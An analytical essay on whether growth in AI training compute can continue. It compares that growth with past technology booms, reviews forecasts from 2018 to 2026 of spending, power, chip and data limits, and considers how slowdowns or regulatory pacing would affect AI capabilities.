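Overall, AI in 2026 looks more like telecom in 1998, when the industry still expected to need everything it was building, than like telecom in 2001. This comparison offers some reassurance about the next year but very little about 2028, when much of the capacity companies are now ordering will open.

### Falling cost or rising spending

Telecom traffic could keep growing after investment collapsed because the cost of carrying it kept falling. Falling costs can sustain growth on a fixed budget for as long as engineers find improvements, but growth that depends on rising spending ends when buyers can't or won't pay more.

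Moore's law lasted about fifty years largely because the cost of a transistor kept falling. Spending on AI training can't keep growing at its present pace for nearly that long. The compute for Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. If that cost grew 3.5× a year, a single training run would cost $1 trillion in 2031, nearly as much as the large cloud companies are expected to invest in 2027.

Epoch AI compared training compute with some of the fastest technological expansions in recent history. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates for genome sequencing, mobile phones and solar power. The figures for supercomputers and for the length of Britain's railway network are approximate. The supercomputer figures come from comparing the record machines on the TOP500 list.

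| Trend | Peak growth per year | Years | Main source of growth | Why it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training compute | 5× | 2020 to now | Spending, for about three quarters | – |
| Genome sequencing | 3.3× | 2008–2015 | Falling cost, after new machines replaced an older method | Laboratories had finished switching, and costs fell more slowly |
| Mobile phones | 2× | 1980–1987 | New customers | The number of users was already larger, and most people need only one phone |
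| Fastest supercomputer | 1.9× | 1993–2013 | Faster chips, and more of them in each machine | Chips improved more slowly, and power and budgets limited the machines' size |
| Solar capacity | 1.5× | 2001–2010 | Subsidized spending, with help from falling cost | Governments cut subsidies, and the industry was larger |
| British railways | 1.2× | 1844–1850 | Shareholders' money | Investors had overestimated demand |

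Solar power is famous for its falling cost, but most of the growth in its total capacity has come from higher spending. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar modules have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 1.1 times as many modules each year, so spending has to grow about 1.35× a year for capacity to grow 1.5×. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth, roughly the same share as for AI training compute. Falling costs probably contributed less than the remaining quarter, because module prices stopped falling for several of those years.

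The same calculation for American mobile phones gives a similar result. In Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, subscribers grew 485-fold between 1985 and 2000 and revenue grew 140-fold, so about four fifths of the growth came from customers spending more in total. Subscriber growth slowed from 1.85× a year in the late 1980s to 1.28× a year in the late 1990s.

Genome sequencing is the only trend here that grew nearly as fast as AI compute, and its growth depended much more on falling costs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing DNA fell by an average of 57% a year, which would explain about 70% of 3.3-fold annual growth. Even so, the fast growth lasted only seven years.

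Spending on a new technology can become very large relative to the economy before it stops, as it did with railways. British investors put roughly £200 million into them during the boom of the 1840s, equal to about 40% of a year's economic output. Odlyzko (2005), in *Technobubbles*, argues that both this boom and the internet boom collapsed because of a gross and foreseeable overestimate of demand.

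### How reliably costs keep falling

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested whether falling costs keep falling, using yearly figures on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The study fitted several formulas to the data up to a given past year, then compared their forecasts with what happened later.

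Two formulas did best. The first is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The second is Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x reduces cost by the same percentage, supposedly because companies learn by producing.

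Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts, because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production x grows at a constant rate g, then x^(−w) falls at a constant rate w × g, and the two laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one law forecasts badly, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

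If spending on AI chips stopped growing, Wright's law would predict much slower progress than a law based on time alone. Suppose cumulative output, measured in computing power, has been tripling every year while performance per dollar grew 1.49×. Then the exponent in Wright's law, w, is ln 1.49/ln 3, or 0.36, and each doubling of output cuts the cost of computing by about 22%. With a fixed budget, each doubling would take longer than the last. After five years, performance per dollar would have risen only 2.4-fold under Wright's law, compared with 7.3-fold if it kept growing 1.49× a year. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making phone and computer chips. Still, even the part of compute growth that comes from better chips may depend on rising spending.

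Farmer and Lafond studied how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out, so a bad year raises the whole future path of costs. A forecaster estimates the average change from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

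K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from estimating the average from only a few years of data, and it dominates in long forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on just five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This was because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it, so they adjusted the model to account for that. In forecasts of more than about eleven years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted.

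Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. For one that improves as fast as AI chips, Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a K of about 0.32. The next table applies their adjusted model to Nvidia's chips, whose performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year over nine years.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of performance per dollar | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
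| 1 | 1.5× | 1.1–2.1× |
| 5 | 7× | 2.3–24× |
| 10 | 54× | 8–390× |

Some further improvement is therefore very likely, but a steady nine-year trend is much weaker evidence about the next ten years than it looks on a graph.

Both studies selected technologies that had done well. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of production data, which excludes most failures. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because costs weren't clearly falling. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. This selection matters little for AI chips, because their costs have clearly fallen and they resemble the transistors and memory chips in the sample.

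A much more important limitation is that neither study tested forecasts of spending. Spending is easier to reverse than technical progress, because companies can halve a budget in a year but engineers still know how to make cheap chips. Telecom capex shows how badly the method can fail. A forecaster who applied the adjusted model in 2000, using the four previous yearly changes, would have predicted about $209 billion for 2003, with a likely range of $170–255 billion, but the actual figure was $57 billion.

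Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grows exponentially, which is some evidence that spending trends persist too, but the production they studied grew much more slowly than spending on AI training. Solar production, for example, doubled about every three years. The two studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a unit of compute, but they provide little evidence about the spending that drives most of the growth in total training compute.

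### A telecom-sized fall in AI spending

The telecom boom is the most informative comparison for spending on AI compute. Telecom companies also built expensive infrastructure years ahead of demand, with money from lenders and suppliers, for a technology that turned out to be as useful as its supporters expected.

Suppose the large cloud companies' capex peaks at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then falls by the same percentages as telecom capex did after 2000, while performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year.

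| Year | Capex | New supply of AI compute (2027 = 1) | New supply if it kept growing 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1tn | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | $1.03tn | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 2029 | $0.67tn | 1.35 | 6.3 |
| 2030 | $0.53tn | 1.6 | 15.6 |

Better chips would roughly make up for the lost spending, so the industry would still add more computing power in 2030 than in 2027, but only about a tenth as much as on the present trend. If chips improved only 1.2× a year, as Wright's law suggests they might when spending stops growing, new supply in 2030 would be about 17% lower than in 2027. Customers could still use AI more every year during such a bust, as internet traffic grew through the telecom bust, so growing use would not by itself show that training compute was still on its trend.

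The telecom bust shows that such a fall in investment is possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely it is or when it would come. Carriers cut investment when prices collapsed and lenders withdrew, and neither has happened in AI so far. Falling rental prices for chips would be the clearest early sign that this was about to change.

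## How forecasts of compute growth have fared, 2018 to 2026

Forecasters have predicted an end to the rapid growth of AI training compute since 2018, when OpenAI first measured it. Early forecasters were right that growth would slow, but the industry has spent far more than they thought plausible. Most newer forecasts put the next slowdown between 2028 and 2030.

### The trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI thought this growth could continue "for several more years". The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Companies also used most of their AI computing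 power for inference and could move some of it to training. OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually but gave no date.

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out a date. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold a year and chips were improving much more slowly, so by Carey's estimate the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, a share it had reached with the Manhattan Project. The time left is then

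log₁₀(ceiling / $10 million) × years per tenfold increase

By this estimate, companies could sustain the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6 years, so it had to end by about 2024. If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last until 2028. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told Congress that he expected another five years of growth at the same rate, which Carey called a bold prediction.

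The trend ended much sooner than either of them expected. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note from early 2021, puts the end at about the time OpenAI published its analysis. Compute for the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. The note estimates that a run that kept up with the old trend would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

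### A training run as expensive as the American economy

Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same 3.4-month doubling trend in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They priced the compute at Google's rental rates for its TPU chips and compared the cost of the largest run with the costs of some famous projects.

| A single training run would cost as much as | Date on the 2018 trend |
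|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5bn) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25bn) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP (about $450bn) | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | June 2026 |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so.

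Lohn and Musser saw two other obstacles, the supply of AI chips and the communication between them. They estimated that by December 2025, a training run that kept to the trend would occupy every AI chip in the world's cloud data centers for three years. Models had also become too large for a single chip. Developers had to split each copy of Megatron-Turing, a large language model from 2021, across 280 chips, which had to keep passing results to each other. Lohn and Musser considered this communication arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

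These forecasts were right that growth in training compute would slow rather than stop. Had the earlier trend continued, training compute would have reached about 5×10^29 FLOP by July 2025, a thousand times as much as Grok 4 used.

Some forecasters underestimated how much compute developers would still add. They thought progress would depend more on better algorithms, so they advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Training compute for language models then grew about fivefold a year. Engineers also learned to manage the data traffic between chips, and by 2024 the largest training systems had about 100,000 chips.

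In one example, Lohn and Musser estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 chips a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. At the chip speed they assumed, that is about 4×10^26 FLOP. Three and a half years later, xAI, a private company, used slightly more compute to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $500 million.

### Why they were right about growth but not about money

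Training compute could grow more than tenfold a year after 2012 because it started from a very small base. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Most large experiments used one to eight such chips until 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Once researchers had software that divided the work among chips, they could multiply the number of chips on an ordinary research budget. When the largest runs reached thousands of chips, another tenfold increase needed a decision by a company's board. AlphaGo Zero, an outlier, also made the trend look steeper.

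Spending on the largest runs kept growing after that, but more slowly. Carey's figures imply that costs were growing 5× to 8× a year in 2018, while Epoch AI later estimated about 3.5× a year.

No known training run has reached Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for a single experiment, but spending on the equipment behind such runs passed that amount long ago. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per megawatt, the part of Colossus 2 that is already running cost about $47 billion. Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment.

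Companies can spend this much because a lab can train a model on a cluster for a few months and then use the same chips to serve customers. The Apollo program and the search for the Higgs boson had no customers, so their budgets were a poor basis for predicting what investors would pay for AI.

### What would be possible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. It started from growth of 4× a year and estimated how far each of four constraints would allow that growth to continue, giving its estimates as 80% confidence intervals.

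| Constraint | What one run could use | Largest possible run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Several months of training steps, one after another | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, and GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, then chips.

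Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, used 4×10^25 FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a shorter number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or about 6 gigawatts.

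To estimate the power available for training, Epoch AI assumed that American data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that 60 gigawatts of this would serve purposes other than AI. That leaves 30 gigawatts for AI, of which one company could use about a quarter, or 8 gigawatts, for a single training run.

This forecast now looks too cautious. It implies that AI capacity would grow 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can already draw about 20 gigawatts, although some are outside the United States. The study assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, but xAI and others installed their own generators.

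Epoch AI calculated that even if a developer had to pay for new gas plants with carbon capture and for the gas they burned, its hardware costs would rise by only about 20%. It expected this increase to reach 40% by 2030 because newer chips draw more power per dollar of purchase price.

Epoch AI's forecast of chip supply has held up well. It expected the number of chips made to grow 1.3× to 2× a year and their speed 1.44× a year, so supply would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The observed rate since 2024 is 2.5×. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 16 million H100s running for six months at 40% of their peak speed. If one lab could get a fifth of the world's chips, that run would require a world supply of close to 100 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia alone may make nearly that many in 2028. Epoch AI also correctly expected packaging and memory to limit production before processor wafers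 did, though wafers have become scarce too.

**Data.** Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. A common rule, known as Chinchilla, recommends 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the best use of the data is therefore a run of

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of roughly 8×10^28 FLOP. Images and video might each add about as much data as the text, which would triple the total and allow a run about ten times larger.

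Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that text will run out sooner. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less compute to reach the same quality, but more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support a training run of only 6×10^27 FLOP. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which would raise the limit 25-fold, to 1.6×10^29 FLOP, but a lot of web text is too low in quality to be worth repeating.

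Labs can also train on synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Epoch AI left it out of its 2024 estimate. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI thought human-written public text might run out before 2027 but expected synthetic data to fill the gap. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reportedly turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions of generated ones. Generating data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. It also uses more compute, which labs would have to divide between generating data and training on it.

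**Latency.** A model must finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they teach the model little more. Suppose a lab trains one model in data centers across the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Synchronizing the sites after each batch takes about 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could learn from 1.4×10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6×10^31 FLOP. That is 300 times the size that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, so latency would limit only much larger runs.

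### How fast compute has to grow to get there

Training compute could grow more slowly than its present trend and still reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 if a lab has already trained a model larger than Grok 4. If none has, compute would need to grow by close to 4.4× a year.

| Starting point | Increase needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 in July 2025 (5×10^26 FLOP) | 400-fold | 3.0× |
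| Grok 4's size, if it is still the record in December 2026 | 400-fold | 4.4× |
| 5×10^27 FLOP in December 2026, if the 5× trend has held | 40-fold | 2.5× |

The last case requires the supply of chips to grow only as fast as it has recently. If the trend has held until now, the largest run could reach 2×10^29 FLOP without using a larger share of the world's chips than today's largest run does. There might also be enough power, since the largest site should pass 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030 even if its growth slows as expected.

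In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI predicted runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, half the 2024 figure. It expected the necessary cluster to cost about $200 billion and argued that spending plans already supported the trend until 2028. It named three developments that could change the trend:

- a change in how society treats AI, such as a loss of confidence among investors or tight regulation
- shortages of chips or energy
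- a change in how labs produce AI, such as the automation of much of their research, which could speed growth up

The financial part of Epoch AI's forecast has so far been too cautious. It assumed that revenue would keep growing 3× a year, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5× in the first eight months of 2026. A war or a general recession could still interrupt investment.

### A slowdown around 2028 to 2030

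Nesov expects money to run out soon after 2028. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. He calculates that the speed of the largest training systems would therefore rise 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. Chip performance per dollar improves only 1.4× a year, so sustaining that growth costs more each year.

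| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5bn |
| 2026 | $22–28bn |
| 2028 | $140bn |
| 2030 | $770bn |

Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 one impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stops growing, compute for the largest runs will grow only 1.4× a year. Compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

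Commenters on the essay thought this overstated the slowdown. One argued that Nvidia would have to accept lower margins if demand stopped growing, which would let the same budget buy more chips. Another calculated growth from chip production and chip improvement instead of spending, and got 1.56× a year. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would shorten the 22-year wait by at most 2.8 years, because margins can be removed only once. With the 1.49× improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the wait would be 19 years.

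Nesov's forecast has been accurate so far. His figures imply 1.0 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents for Abilene, which had 1.02 million in late November 2026. But Colossus 2 is larger and cost about twice as much as he expected for the largest system. The $140 billion system forecast for 2028 looks easier to pay for than it did in 2025, because its price is only about a third more than the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August. A $770 billion system in 2030 would still take about two thirds of the capex that analysts expect from the large cloud companies that year.

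Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Josh You argued that the slowdown will come when frontier labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, and that avoiding it would require AI to transform the economy. Josh You does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because even with constant spending, companies would keep adding to the chips they own, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could keep improving models. Edelman and Ho's argument about longer lead times also points to slower growth toward the end of the decade.

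### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect what AI can do. It measures ability by METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

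In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. The growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, are then related by

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here γ measures how much the horizon responds to extra compute, λ measures how much experiments contribute to new ideas, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a lab splits its compute between training and experiments in a fixed ratio, C and E grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14. In a slowdown, labs therefore train smaller models than they otherwise would and find better algorithms more slowly.

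OpenAI's compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, about 3.3× a year. If its budget stopped growing and chips improved 1.49× a year, then under the model the horizon would double every 21 months, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

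A test of the model compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in compute. After allowing for differences between model families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delays would be longer, at seven years instead of two for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

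The model's weakest assumption is that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that algorithms improve rapidly without much more compute. Pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the model because growth in compute explains so little of the change. OpenAI has also raised its spending forecast since 2025, so the slowdown may be milder than in the paper's example.

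### Deliberate limits

Most of these forecasts cover only economic and technical limits. *AI in 2030* mentions tight regulation, but its main forecast assumes that present trends continue. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate before 2030, and gives shortages of data and energy as examples of what might slow it. Yet export controls had already shown that governments can slow the growth of training compute, at least in another country.

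In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

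The waiting period would probably have little effect on compute. Suppose a lab trains a much stronger model every year, each with five times the compute of the last. If every generation took two or three months longer, growth would fall from 5× to between 3.6× and 4.0× a year. This is close to the largest slowdown the rule could cause, because data centers would keep adding chips during the wait and the next run could be larger to make up for it. The lab could also continue some of the work without the new model's help.

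A power to block training could matter much more. If a government stopped the largest runs for a year, the record for training compute would not rise, but the installed stock of chips would keep growing because labs have already signed contracts for much of the new capacity. Labs would use the chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. If lenders expected such blocks to last, they would probably finance fewer large clusters, and the stock would grow more slowly too.

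Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### Errors the forecasts share

Early forecasters extrapolated a growth rate from a brief period of catching up. OpenAI suggested that the trend might continue. Carey calculated that continuing it would lead to absurd results, as did Lohn and Musser. Their calculations ruled out growth of more than tenfold a year, but did not show whether growth would slow to fivefold a year or to the pace of chip improvement.

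Several forecasters also capped spending at what seemed reasonable at the time. They gave too little weight to revenue, which grew along with the models and encouraged investors to fund further growth. Nesov avoids part of this error by making the forecast depend on commercial success, but nobody can reliably predict that success. Epoch AI made a similar mistake about power when it assumed that supply would grow no faster than existing forecasts, even though high demand gave companies a reason to exceed them.

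Misjudging the most that investors will pay for training now causes a larger error in forecasts of when the trend will end than it did in 2018. When costs grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a spending ceiling set ten times too low put the end just over a year too early. With costs growing 3.5× a year, forecasters who agree about the trend but disagree tenfold about the ceiling can differ by 22 months on when it will end.
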